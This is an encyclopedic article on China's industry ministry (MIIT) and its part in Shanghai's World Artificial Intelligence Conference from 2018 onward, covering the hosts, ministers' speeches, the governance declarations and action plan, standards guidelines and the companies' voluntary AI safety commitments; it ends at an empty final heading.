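# China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

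## Who runs the conference, and MIIT's part from 2018 to 2022

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly trade fair and conference on artificial intelligence, held in Shanghai since September 2018. Since 2024 its official title has also included the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, a diplomatic gathering. Companies exhibit products, researchers and executives speak at forums, juries award prizes, and buyers and investors sign agreements. The 2026 edition ran from 17 to 20 July. Before it opened, Xinhua's *Shanghai enters "AI moment" with upcoming 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) put the program at more than 140 forums and the exhibition at over 100,000 square meters, with more than 1,100 companies. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reported over 400,000 visitors and 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) in intended purchases. Official representatives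 came from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the Chinese ministry for manufacturing, telecommunications, electronics and software. It took its present form in 2008, when it succeeded the Ministry of Information Industry, and its minister is a member of the State Council, China's cabinet. The ministry's work is wide-ranging. In the days before the first WAIC, China Electronics News (2018), a newspaper that MIIT supervises, reported on its front page that Minister Miao Wei had called for breakthroughs in chips, smart sensors and low-power networks while in the city of Wuxi, and that Vice Minister Chen Zhaoxiong had attended a meeting in Durban of communications ministers from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South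 Africa. MIIT deals with AI both as a product of the electronics and software industries and as a tool for factories. Other central bodies, which also host WAIC, handle economic planning, science policy, the regulation of online content and diplomacy.

Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, traces the conference to two policies from 2017. In July the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and in October Shanghai issued its own measures. Thome also notes that the city's AI action plan for 2019–2021 listed the conference among its "hub-type innovation platforms". According to China Daily, the conference was meant to gather ideas, technology, talent and capital, and to help build a world-class AI industry cluster. In Thome's reading, it began as a forum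 for publicizing domestic policy and only gradually became a platform for China's views on how the world should govern AI.

### The hosts

A host (主办) of a Chinese official event is a body in whose name the event takes place. When Shanghai's deputy mayor Wu Qing presented the first WAIC to the press on 4 July 2018, it had seven hosts (TechNode, 2018): the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry; the Ministry of Science and Technology; MIIT; the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; the Chinese Academy of Sciences; the Chinese Academy of Engineering; and the Shanghai government. The State Council approved the conference but did not host it.

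By 2021 the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of scientific societies, had joined the hosts, and China Daily listed eight hosts for that year. For 2026 Xinhua counted "six central government ministries and commissions" among the hosts but named only the Foreign Ministry and the NDRC. Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet, gives the full list on its event page, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议* (2026). The four that Xinhua left unnamed are MIIT, the education ministry, the science ministry and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees the central government's companies. Xinhua named four other hosts separately, making ten in all.

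| Host | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission | yes | yes | yes |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | yes | yes | yes |
| MIIT | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | yes | yes | yes |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | yes | yes | yes |
| Shanghai government | yes | yes | yes |
| Chinese Academy of Engineering | yes | yes | no |
| China Association for Science and Technology | no | yes | yes |
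| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | no | no | yes |
| Ministry of Education | no | no | yes |
| State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission | no | no | yes |

The Chinese Academy of Engineering is the only host that has left. It was still a host in July 2021, according to its own *2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Held in Shanghai* (2021), but was no longer one by 2026. The exact years of the changes are uncertain. The Foreign Ministry could plausibly have joined with the High-Level Meeting in 2024, but the three lists show only that it joined after the 2021 edition.

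MIIT has stayed on the lists throughout and has moved up slightly. It comes after the science ministry in the 2018 and 2021 lists, but third in Yicai's, ahead of both the education and science ministries. Official lists in China tend to follow protocol, so the new order may reflect the ministry's weight in AI policy, though it is weak evidence of that and doesn't show who did the work. Officials from other ministries were prominent in presenting the 2026 conference to the public. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the NDRC, spoke about it at a press conference in June, according to Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026). Sun Xiaobo took questions for the Foreign Ministry at the conference's own press briefing on 7 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

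### Who does the work

The city does most of the practical work. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization covers industry and information technology within the city, much as MIIT does for the country. One of its units is responsible for organizing and coordinating "international exchanges and cooperation such as the World Artificial Intelligence Conference", according to the commission's *Division of Artificial Intelligence Development* (2018). The commission's work is separate from MIIT's, because the commission is a department of the Shanghai government, which is a host in its own right.

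The commission's notices show that its duties extended to practical details. Five days before the first conference opened, its leaders reviewed contingency plans for electricity and communications and the arrangements for receiving guests, according to *Two commissions held a mobilization meeting of service assurance* (2018). A year later, the commission called together its entire staff, and its chairman, Wu Jincheng, told them to carry out the decisions of the conference's organizing committee (*The Commission mobilization meeting for 2019 World Artificial Intelligence Conference was convened*, 2019).

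Shanghai officials ran that committee's office. In December 2020, about 120 people met to review the 2020 conference and begin preparations for 2021. The office's director was then Chen Mingbo, deputy secretary-general of the city government, and Zhang Ying, a vice chair of the commission, reported on the office's behalf. *The summary meeting of 2020 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) Cloud Summit* (2020), the commission's account of the meeting, names officials from the city government, its districts, and local party and youth organizations, but none from MIIT. At the equivalent meeting in February 2022, Wu Jincheng spoke for the office, and Donghao Lansheng, a Shanghai services group, presented the program and announced the first corporate partners, according to the commission's *The summary meeting of World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2021* (2022).

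Beijing may still have influenced the conference. The commission did not list the committee's members in these notices, and MIIT may have had a seat on it or a say over the program. But the notices do show that the people who booked the halls, recruited the exhibitors and planned the forums worked for Shanghai. MIIT's status as a host therefore does not prove that it wrote, chose or approved anything that came out of the conference. Evidence of its own contribution has to come from what its officials said and did there.

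### 2018 and 2019

The first conference opened on 17 September 2018 with Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary, reading a letter from Xi Jinping. Xi wrote that AI was bringing new problems in law, security, employment, ethics and government, that countries would have to work on these together, and that China was willing to share the results of its own development. Vice Premier Liu He then gave a speech on industry, saying that China had found its own path in AI, with market demand driving basic research and technology. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018) and China Electronics News both describe the opening, but neither mentions a speaker from MIIT. China Electronics News is the ministry's own newspaper, so it would probably have mentioned the minister if he had spoken.

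According to the same front page, Miao Wei had helped open the World Internet of Things Exposition in Wuxi two days earlier, which MIIT hosted with the science ministry and Jiangsu province. He gave a speech there, after touring the stands and questioning company managers the day before. MIIT came first among the three hosts in Wuxi and sent its minister, whereas in Shanghai it was one of seven hosts and a vice premier spoke for the central government at the opening.

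MIIT did take part at a lower level. Wang Weiming, deputy head of its department of science and technology, told the 2018 conference that China had made great leaps in developing core AI technologies, as Shine's *Shanghai to develop AI technologies and applications as a "strategic choice"* (2018) reported. That week, an article about the conference in the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao, *让人工智能真正“点亮”实体经济* (2018), also mentioned an MIIT list of 106 projects by 106 companies that combined AI with the "real economy", the official term for the part of the economy that makes goods and provides non-financial services. The companies included Cambricon, a chip designer, and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. MIIT had published the list on its own website rather than announcing it at WAIC.

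The ministry's part in 2019 is harder to establish. On 18 June, Zhu Xiumei, a deputy director of the same MIIT department, sat beside a science ministry official at a city press briefing on the conference and answered questions. The commission's record of the briefing, *2019 World Artificial Intelligence Conference will be held in Shanghai* (2019), omits her answers. The second conference ran from 29 to 31 August, with two summit forums on the first day, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai hosts 2019 World Artificial Intelligence Conference to boost innovation* (2019). It is unclear whether an MIIT minister or vice minister spoke there.

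In May 2019 Shanghai gained two national zones for trying out AI: an innovation application pilot zone in its Pudong district, and a citywide zone for "new generation" AI development. The commission credited both to the city and "the relevant state ministries and commissions", without saying which. If MIIT was among them, this would count as a concrete act by the ministry. Officials from MIIT and the science ministry both attended the June briefing, so each ministry may have backed one of the zones, and an "application" zone would suit MIIT's field, but this is only an inference. The zones date from three months before the conference, so MIIT did not announce them there.

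### 2020 to 2022

The first minister on record as speaking at the conference is Miao Wei, who spoke in July 2020, in his last weeks in office. That year's conference was a "cloud summit", held largely online. China Daily's *Quotable quotes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2020) includes an extract from his remarks but does not indicate whether he appeared in person or by video. He said that some Chinese applications, such as speech recognition, led the world, and he put China's core AI industries at more than 51 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) at the end of 2019, with more than 2,600 companies. The extract covers the industry's progress and contains no new policy.

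There is no record of a speech in 2021 by Miao's successor, Xiao Yaqing. According to the engineering academy's account of the opening on 8 July, Shanghai's mayor presided, Hong Kong's chief executive and a United Nations official appeared by video, and the heads of Baidu, Tencent, Siemens and other companies gave keynotes. The account mentions nobody from MIIT, but this is weak evidence that the ministry had no speaker at the conference. The academy may have left out lesser speakers, and the conference went on for two more days, with about a hundred forums.

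The 2021 edition is the best documented of the early ones because the organizers published a review of it, World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021). Exhibition space grew from 5,000 square meters in 2018 to 17,000 in 2019 and 40,000 in 2021, and the number of exhibitors rose from 142 to 303 and then 324. The organizers counted 1,261 speakers and 140,000 visitors in 2021. Their list of results is mostly about business, but it also includes a white paper on trustworthy AI and a blue book on AI and the rule of law. Governance documents were therefore coming out at WAIC at least two years before the declarations that made it known for them. The organizers did not name the bodies that issued these two documents, and nothing in the review connects either document to MIIT.

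Sources disagree about which years the investment totals in such reviews cover. The organizers attributed 155 signed projects to the 2021 conference. China Daily attributed the same 155 projects, worth 110.7 billion yuan, to 2020 and 2021 together, and Wang (2022), in *The 5th World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, spread them over all four years since 2018.

The fifth conference was due in July 2022 but opened on 1 September. It was smaller, with about 200 exhibitors in 15,000 square meters. Jin Zhuanglong, who had become minister in July, addressed the opening ceremony by video. He called WAIC "an important platform for promoting AI industrial communications and collaborations" and said that China's core AI industry had passed 400 billion yuan, with more than 3,000 companies. He also said MIIT would promote the "deep integration" of AI with the real economy, but Wang's report of the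 speech includes no program, budget or rule for doing this.

Jin's figures, compared with Miao's, imply that the industry grew almost eightfold in under three years while the number of companies rose by about 15 percent. Revenue per company would have gone from roughly 20 million yuan to more than 130 million. That is hard to believe, and a change in what counts as "core" is a more likely explanation, since neither report defines the term. Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng, said at the same ceremony that the output of the city's larger AI companies had exceeded 300 billion yuan in 2021. That would be three quarters of Jin's national total for a city with about a third of the country's AI specialists, which also suggests that definitions varied. The two ministers' figures are best read as separate snapshots rather than as a growth rate.

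Jin also said that MIIT would "coordinate development and safety". That is the only phrase that touches on the risks of AI in the published extracts of MIIT officials' remarks to the conference between 2018 and 2022. Xi had raised law, employment and ethics in his letter to the first conference four years earlier.

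## The governance declarations of 2023 and 2024

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit on China's overseas investment program (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). China's ambassador confirmed the place five days later, when he sent the text to the UN secretary-general (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The Initiative is China's best-known early statement on governing AI. It is easy to mistake for a WAIC document because the declaration that WAIC published in 2024 repeats much of its language, but the 2023 WAIC had closed more than three months before Xi's speech.

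### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a list of proposals addressed to all countries. Several concern relations between states. Suppliers of AI should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in another country's affairs. Every country, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop AI. China also says it opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but the description fits the American controls on selling advanced chips to China, which had been in force for a year by then.

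The Initiative also calls for testing based on risk levels, ethical review of research, protection of personal data, and AI that people can review, monitor and trace and that always remains under human control. It urges all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI, and calls for public access to AI technology on open-source terms. China also supports UN discussions on setting up an international institution to govern AI. The Initiative has no timetable or budget, and neither the text nor the spokesperson's explanation of it mentions MIIT.

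### WAIC 2023

The sixth WAIC, from 6 to 8 July 2023, was still mainly a trade event. *China's AI industry achieves fruitful outcomes* (Xie, Shen and Huang, 2023) reported 133 forums, 400 exhibitors and more than 177,000 visits, all records. A week before the opening, however, the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) promised forums on AI governance, research ethics and trustworthy AI. It also promised research on the ethics of foundation models (large general-purpose models), risk assessment and the law of self-driving cars, as well as an "initiative" on generative AI, but did not say who would issue it.

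The conference does not appear to have adopted a governance statement in its own name in 2023. *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023), a Shanghai Daily report that the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality republished, lists the results announced at the opening as a humanoid robot, an alliance for sharing training data and a center for evaluating large models.

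The main international result was the Global Alliance on Artificial Intelligence for Industry and Manufacturing (AIM-Global), which brings together governments, international organizations and companies. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), the UN agency that helps poorer countries to industrialize, launched it on 6 July, with Shanghai's government as a founding partner. Zou Ciyong, UNIDO's managing director, said the alliance would support research, develop ethical guidelines and recommend policies, and that AI centers in different regions would follow. UNIDO's *WAIC* lists nine people who launched it together, none of them from MIIT. They included Zou, Shanghai's vice mayor Liu Duo, a Venezuelan vice minister and managers from China Telecom, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba.

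Xu Xiaolan, a vice minister, represented MIIT at the opening. She said the core AI industry had more than 4,300 companies and put its size at 500 billion yuan ($69 billion), about 100 billion yuan more than her minister, Jin Zhuanglong, had reported ten months earlier. According to Wang Ke (2023), in *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*, Xu said that MIIT would keep concentrating on combining AI with the real economy, and would work on making Chinese software and hardware fit together so that the country had a complete supply chain from chips through algorithm frameworks to large models. She also promised faster work on policies for the industry, according to Ma (2023) in *China to accelerate AI industry policies*. The published extracts from her speech don't mention risk or international rules.

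### The High-Level Meeting

In 2024 the organizers combined WAIC with a new High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry said at a press conference in June that the event would be an open and inclusive platform for international exchange, where participants could discuss development, security and governance together (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance*, 2024). The Foreign Ministry had not been a host in 2023, but UNIDO (2024) listed it first among the new event's hosts.

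Premier Li Qiang, a former Shanghai party secretary, opened the event on 4 July. About 1,000 people attended the ceremony, including the president of Brazil's supreme court and Dilma Rousseff, the head of the New Development Bank.

Li made three suggestions, according to *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. First, countries should do research together and let data and equipment move across borders. Second, they should help developing countries build their AI capabilities, and offer cheap AI services to small companies and the public. Third, they should coordinate their rules and technical standards through an international mechanism open to all. Li also pointed to a resolution on AI capacity building that China had proposed and the UN General Assembly had adopted unanimously.

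Diplomats also had their own session, a ministerial roundtable where more than 30 nations discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, according to *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024 by the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI.

### The Shanghai Declaration

The conference published the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* on the same day. The full text (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) has five headings.

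The first and longest part, on development, begins with research in fields such as healthcare, education and agriculture. The drafters promise to monitor and reduce the effects of AI on employment, to distribute AI infrastructure fairly, and to let data flow freely within the law. They want industry to adopt AI more widely, starting with manufacturing, logistics and mining, and they want the related technologies and standards shared. They also say that each country should write AI laws that suit its own conditions, and that foreign suppliers should follow them.

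The declaration's second section covers safety. It gives most weight to data security and privacy, and calls for countries' data protection policies to work together. It encourages each country to set up ethical reviews and a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and encourages industry to add its own codes of conduct. It also promises joint action against hacking, disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organized crime. The section does not define the risk levels or specify a test that a system would have to pass.

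The declaration's third heading, on governance institutions, calls for a global mechanism with the UN as its "main channel" and a stronger voice for developing countries. It also calls for exchanging methods of testing, certification and regulation with international organizations, and for stronger accountability for how people use AI.

The last two headings cover public participation and social welfare. Under the first, the drafters agree to use consultations and surveys to involve the public in decisions about AI, and to teach people about the technology and its safety. Under the second, they promise to apply AI to healthcare, education, elderly care, and environmental problems such as energy use and biodiversity loss.

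Much of this comes from the Initiative, including the wish for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. But the two texts differ in several places.

| Subject | Initiative (October 2023) | Shanghai Declaration (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to technology | Against exclusive groups, monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | "Avoid technical barriers" |
| Open source | AI available on open-source terms | Not mentioned |
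| Military AI | Prudence, above all from major countries | Not mentioned |
| International body | UN discussions on a new institution | A global mechanism, with the UN as main channel |
| Employment | Not mentioned | Watch and reduce the effects |
| Public consultation | Not mentioned | Consultations and surveys |

The Declaration is milder on China's disputes with the United States, perhaps to make it easier for foreign guests to accept.

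Sources differ on who issued the Declaration. The text uses "we" throughout without identifying anyone. The Foreign Ministry wrote that "the conference" issued it, while China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) credited the city. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) treated it as a statement by China. Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary, presented it, according to TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024) and Concordia AI, whose staff were at the ceremony. The Foreign Ministry's wording is the safest, since a city leader announced the document at an event with several national hosts.

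States do not appear to have signed the Declaration. The text has no list of signatories, and its closing paragraph looks forward to "positive responses from governments", which suggests that governments had not yet agreed to it. The Declaration is also not binding. It consists of promises and encouragement, with no deadlines, no procedure for joining and no body to check compliance.

None of these accounts attributes a role in the Declaration to MIIT. The clauses on manufacturing and standards fall within its field, and as a host it may well have seen a draft, but the evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

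### What MIIT did in the same weeks

MIIT's own contribution to the 2024 opening concerned industry. Its minister, Jin Zhuanglong, and UNIDO's director general, Gerd Müller, launched a center of excellence in Shanghai for AIM-Global, an alliance founded a year earlier with no visible role for the ministry. The center is meant to spread good practice and transfer technology to developing countries. UNIDO's account of the launch and of continuing support from MIIT and the Shanghai government is firm evidence of the ministry's involvement, but it does not say how much money or how many staff they provide. Neither UNIDO nor the Foreign Ministry mentions a speech by Jin.

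The next day Jin took questions at a State Council press conference on the quality of economic growth. Asked about AI and humanoid robots, he grouped AI with hydrogen, new materials and commercial spaceflight as emerging industries, China Electronics News reported. He said China should use its large home market to develop them and foster leading companies that could shape whole industries.

MIIT's most substantial document of that summer was a plan for technical standards. The ministry's science and technology department wrote the first draft alone, dated it 17 January 2024, and gave the public until the end of the month to comment (MIIT, draft *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, 2024). MIIT issued the final version jointly with the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC and the Standardization Administration, which manages national standards.

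The final *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) set three numerical targets for 2026:

- more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI;
- more than 1,000 companies taking part in promoting and applying the standards;
- Chinese participation in writing at least 20 international standards.

The final version dropped the January draft's fourth target, that at least 60 percent of standards projects should deal with key general-purpose technologies and applications. The four bodies also added a part on using AI in industrial production to the original six, one of which covers safety and governance. The new part covers every stage from design and pilot testing to marketing, with separate entries for raw materials, consumer goods and equipment. In the draft, "smart manufacturing" was one of 13 industry applications, next to smart homes and tourism.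 The addition moved the plan closer to MIIT's central task of modernizing factories.

SESEC, which represents European standards organizations in China, described the guidelines as an overhaul of a 2020 version, needed because of large models and the wider use of AI.

The guidelines are dated 5 June 2024, but the government put them online on 2 July, two days before WAIC opened. Xinhua's *China to formulate over 50 standards for AI sector by 2026* (2024) reported them the same day. The publication may have been timed for the conference, but the guidelines were not released there, and their text does not mention it.

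The opening paragraph of both versions lists putting the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice among the reasons for the plan. So MIIT was presenting its standards work as a way of carrying out Xi's proposals six months before the Shanghai Declaration appeared. The connection may be partly a formality, since Chinese ministries routinely cite the leadership's policies at the start of a document. But standards are a practical way to turn a phrase such as "reviewed, monitored and traced" into something an engineer can check, and neither the Initiative nor the Declaration has targets of this kind.

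### How analysts read the Declaration

The Bangladesh Post's *China's ambitions for global AI governance* first appeared in East Asia Forum, an Australian policy journal. The analysis describes the Declaration as short on detail and of little significance on its own. It calls the Initiative and the UN resolution vague too, but says that in all three texts China wants the UN at the center of AI governance and presents itself as a champion of the developing world.

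Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, was more favorable in the same journal. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai 2024) describes the Declaration as a step that extends the Initiative's principles and puts them into effect. The Declaration did add employment and public consultation, but the claim that it puts the principles into effect is harder to support, because it assigned no task to any government or agency.

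Two years later, at least one Chinese account of the country's policy omitted the Shanghai Declaration. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, written for the state broadcaster CGTN, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called the Initiative the "normative foundation" and described the 2025 Action Plan, the Declaration's successor at WAIC, as a move toward practical cooperation (Xiao, 2026). Xiao also remarked that governance does not succeed "because countries issue declarations".

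## 2025: the Global AI Governance Action Plan

Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC for the second year in a row on 26 July 2025. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), he spoke to more than 1,000 representatives from over 40 countries and international organizations. He said that hallucinations (false output that an AI system presents as fact), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI had caused wide concern, and he called AI governance fragmented. *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, lists his three suggestions: wider access to AI, more cooperation on innovation and stronger joint governance. Concordia AI, which had staff in the hall, reported in its *Special Edition* (2025) that his main messages were very similar to those of 2024, though he went into more depth than the published summary.

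Li made one new proposal, a global AI cooperation organization. He said China wanted AI to be "openly shared" and all countries and companies to have equal rights to use it, according to w.media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing* (2025), which cited Reuters. State media said the organization's headquarters would tentatively be in Shanghai. It would aim to deepen cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries catch up and coordinate governance. At a ministerial meeting during the conference, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design it. The government gave no timetable, but the organization was established a year later as WAICO.

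A few days before Li's speech, the White House had published America's AI Action Plan. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a review from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the plan's three subjects as faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. President Trump had called for such a plan in an executive order, so it was national policy with a clear author. The Shanghai document, published in the name of a conference, appealed to "all parties". It also covers innovation and infrastructure, but it approaches international relations mainly through UN bodies and help for developing countries.

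*China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body ANSI, describes the Chinese plan as a bid to shape global rules amid growing technological competition. Shanghai had announced the conference dates by 10 July, so China did not schedule the event as a reply to the American plan. Chinese officials could still have adjusted their plan's text in the last few days, but there is no evidence that they did.

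### The 13 points

The official text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) starts from six principles: AI for good, national sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness, and open cooperation. Most of its 13 points begin with "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage", and none sets a deadline or budget. Several cover areas that MIIT handles within China.

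Points 2 and 3 concern innovation and industrial use. The Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for governments to coordinate their policies, remove barriers to technology and allow bold experiments. It promotes AI in manufacturing, commerce, healthcare, education, agriculture and poverty relief, and encourages countries to share infrastructure and good practice across borders. It also uses the phrase "AI Plus", China's domestic slogan for bringing AI into other industries.

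On infrastructure, point 4 calls for building clean power, next-generation networks, data centers and computing capacity faster, and for helping developing countries use them. It also calls for a "unified computing power standard system", a term the plan doesn't explain. Point 7 adds standards for the energy and water AI consumes, and support for low-power chips and more efficient algorithms.

The eighth point of the Action Plan is about technical standards. It calls for more dialogue between national standards bodies and a role for three international ones: the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency; ISO, whose standards cover most industries; and the IEC, which deals with electrical and electronic equipment. It also calls for companies to help speed up the writing of standards for security, industry and ethics.

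Point 10, on safety, is the most detailed. It calls on governments and developers to assess risks promptly, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. They should also secure training data, spend more on research on AI interpretability, and find ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. The Action Plan also proposes "categorized and tiered management" with a system for testing risk. In a tiered system, regulators sort AI by type and level of risk and place heavier duties on riskier uses. But the plan only calls on governments and developers to "explore" this approach. It doesn't define the tiers, specify the tests or say who would run them.

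The other points cover these subjects:

| Subject | Points | What the drafters ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | 5 | Cross-border developer communities, secure platforms, shared technical documents, and safety guidelines for open-source projects |
| Data | 6 | Lawful flows between countries, jointly built data sets, a possible global sharing platform, and protection against bias and loss of privacy |
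| Public services | 9 | Early use of reliable AI by governments in healthcare, education and transport, with regular safety assessments |
| UN channels | 11 | Support for a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN dialogue on governing it |
| Capacity building | 12 | Joint laboratories, training, and platforms through which countries recognize each other's safety assessments |
| Participation | 1, 13 | Exchanges among companies, researchers and governments |

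The plan again mentions open source, which the Shanghai Declaration of 2024 left out. It omits the Declaration's promise to monitor the effects of AI on employment, and it does not mention military AI.

Neither the text nor any official account of it names a ministry as the drafter. The Foreign Ministry wrote that the conference and the High-Level Meeting had published the plan, and China Daily wrote that the conference had "adopted" it. In *A new paradigm* (2025), Fudan researcher Liu Dian credited "China and global partners" but named no partner. The Foreign Ministry posted the full text on its website the same night, which fits a diplomatic document but doesn't prove that the ministry wrote it.

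MIIT could have contributed to the points on industry, computing and standards, but other agencies work on the same subjects. ANSI says MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration and the market regulator have had key roles in China's domestic AI rules and standards. Any of them could have supplied the wording on standards or risk, so its overlap with MIIT's work is not evidence that the ministry wrote it.

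### What MIIT did in Shanghai

MIIT was one of ten hosts in 2025, the same ten as in 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Government listed it fifth in 2025, behind the education and science ministries, and it later moved up to third.

The ministry's clearest contribution was on open source. Du Guangda, deputy director of its science and technology department, said at the city's press briefing on 10 July that China would release an open-source cooperation initiative at the conference with several organizations (Yicai Global, 2025). AI在线 (2025), a Chinese AI news site, described the initiative as MIIT's and named the OpenAtom Open Source Foundation, the China Developer Network and Open Source China as partners.

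The International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative appeared at the opening ceremony. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes it as a call for joint development, responsible use and respect for intellectual property, but does not name an issuer. Du's remarks are therefore the main evidence of MIIT's role, and they are fairly good evidence because a named official announced the document in advance. The fifth point of the Action Plan, released at the same ceremony, covers similar topics, but Du is not on record as linking the two documents.

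According to AI在线, Du also said that MIIT would promote the creation of an AI development and cooperation center for China and the other BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. Shanghai's press release from the same briefing listed the center among the things the city had already launched. It is unclear from the two statements how the ministry and the city shared the work.

There is no record of a speech by MIIT's minister or a vice minister. Concordia AI names the science minister, Yin Hejun, Ma, and Shanghai's mayor as speakers at the ministerial meeting. *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025), an article in the newspaper that MIIT supervises, quotes scientists and executives but nobody from the ministry. The program included more than ten ministerial forums, so an MIIT official may have spoken at one of them. On the last day of the conference, the ministry was also holding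 a national meeting in Beijing for officials in charge of industry and information technology. The plans it presented there included a national open-source community for AI, according to GMT8 Press (2025), a news aggregator.

### The research institute and the companies' safety commitments

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, was much more visible than the ministry. On 27 July it took part in a BRICS forum that launched a committee of companies for the new center. *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (Wang, 2025) reported that the forum also released guidance for AI companies expanding abroad. CAICT's Wei Kai described an accompanying database covering industrial policy, trade zones and taxes in more than 30 countries and regions.

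Much of the institute's work at the conference was about industry. At the closing ceremony, it started a program with the telecom operator China Unicom on using AI in factories, according to Science and Technology Daily's *"AI+" Ignites New Momentum for New Industrialization* (2025). China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) uses the institute's count of more than 35,000 AI companies worldwide, over 5,100 of them in China.

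The ministry's main contribution on safety came on the afternoon of 26 July, at a session on development and safety. Concordia AI describes the session as the first main forum or plenary at WAIC to focus explicitly on AI safety. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He then led the release of voluntary commitments for Chinese companies, with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others.

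The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) hosted the session. It is a network of Chinese institutions that had introduced itself in France in February as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, called the network's emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI, but also said it faced substantial challenges at home. Huo Fupeng, an official of the economic planning ministry, told the session that the network had government support, becoming the first official to confirm this publicly.

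The commitments themselves date from December 2024, when an industry alliance with CAICT as its secretariat published six of them. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has seven. Companies that sign agree to:

1. appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, set risk baselines and manage risks from development through to use;
2. have specialists attack each model in search of failures before releasing or updating it, and test large models in fields such as industry, medicine, finance and law;
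3. protect training data against deliberate corruption, and stop models from leaking business secrets or private information;
4. monitor the security of hardware and software, simulate attacks on them and prepare an emergency response;
5. tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry;
6. do research on frontier safety, and assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings;
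7. join international discussions of AI safety, share experience and teach people to use AI.

The seventh commitment and the part of the sixth about abuse are new. The sixth no longer mentions AI agents and robots by name, and it leaves "frontier" risks undefined.

Seventeen companies had signed the original commitments. Concordia AI found five new names on the signatories' website, bringing the total to 22. The new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecom equipment maker ZTE.

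These promises are more specific than the Action Plan's point on safety because they commit companies to particular steps, such as testing a model before release. But each company sets its own risk baselines, and the text includes no penalty for breaking a promise. CAICT said it would use disclosure and testing to get companies to keep their promises. It had already published summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI judged too generic to reveal much about what individual companies did.

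The preamble names CAICT as the leader of the effort. CAICT's role is the closest link between MIIT and AI safety at the 2025 conference, but the link is indirect, because the ministry did not issue the commitments and no MIIT official appears in the accounts of the release.

### Reception and the first year

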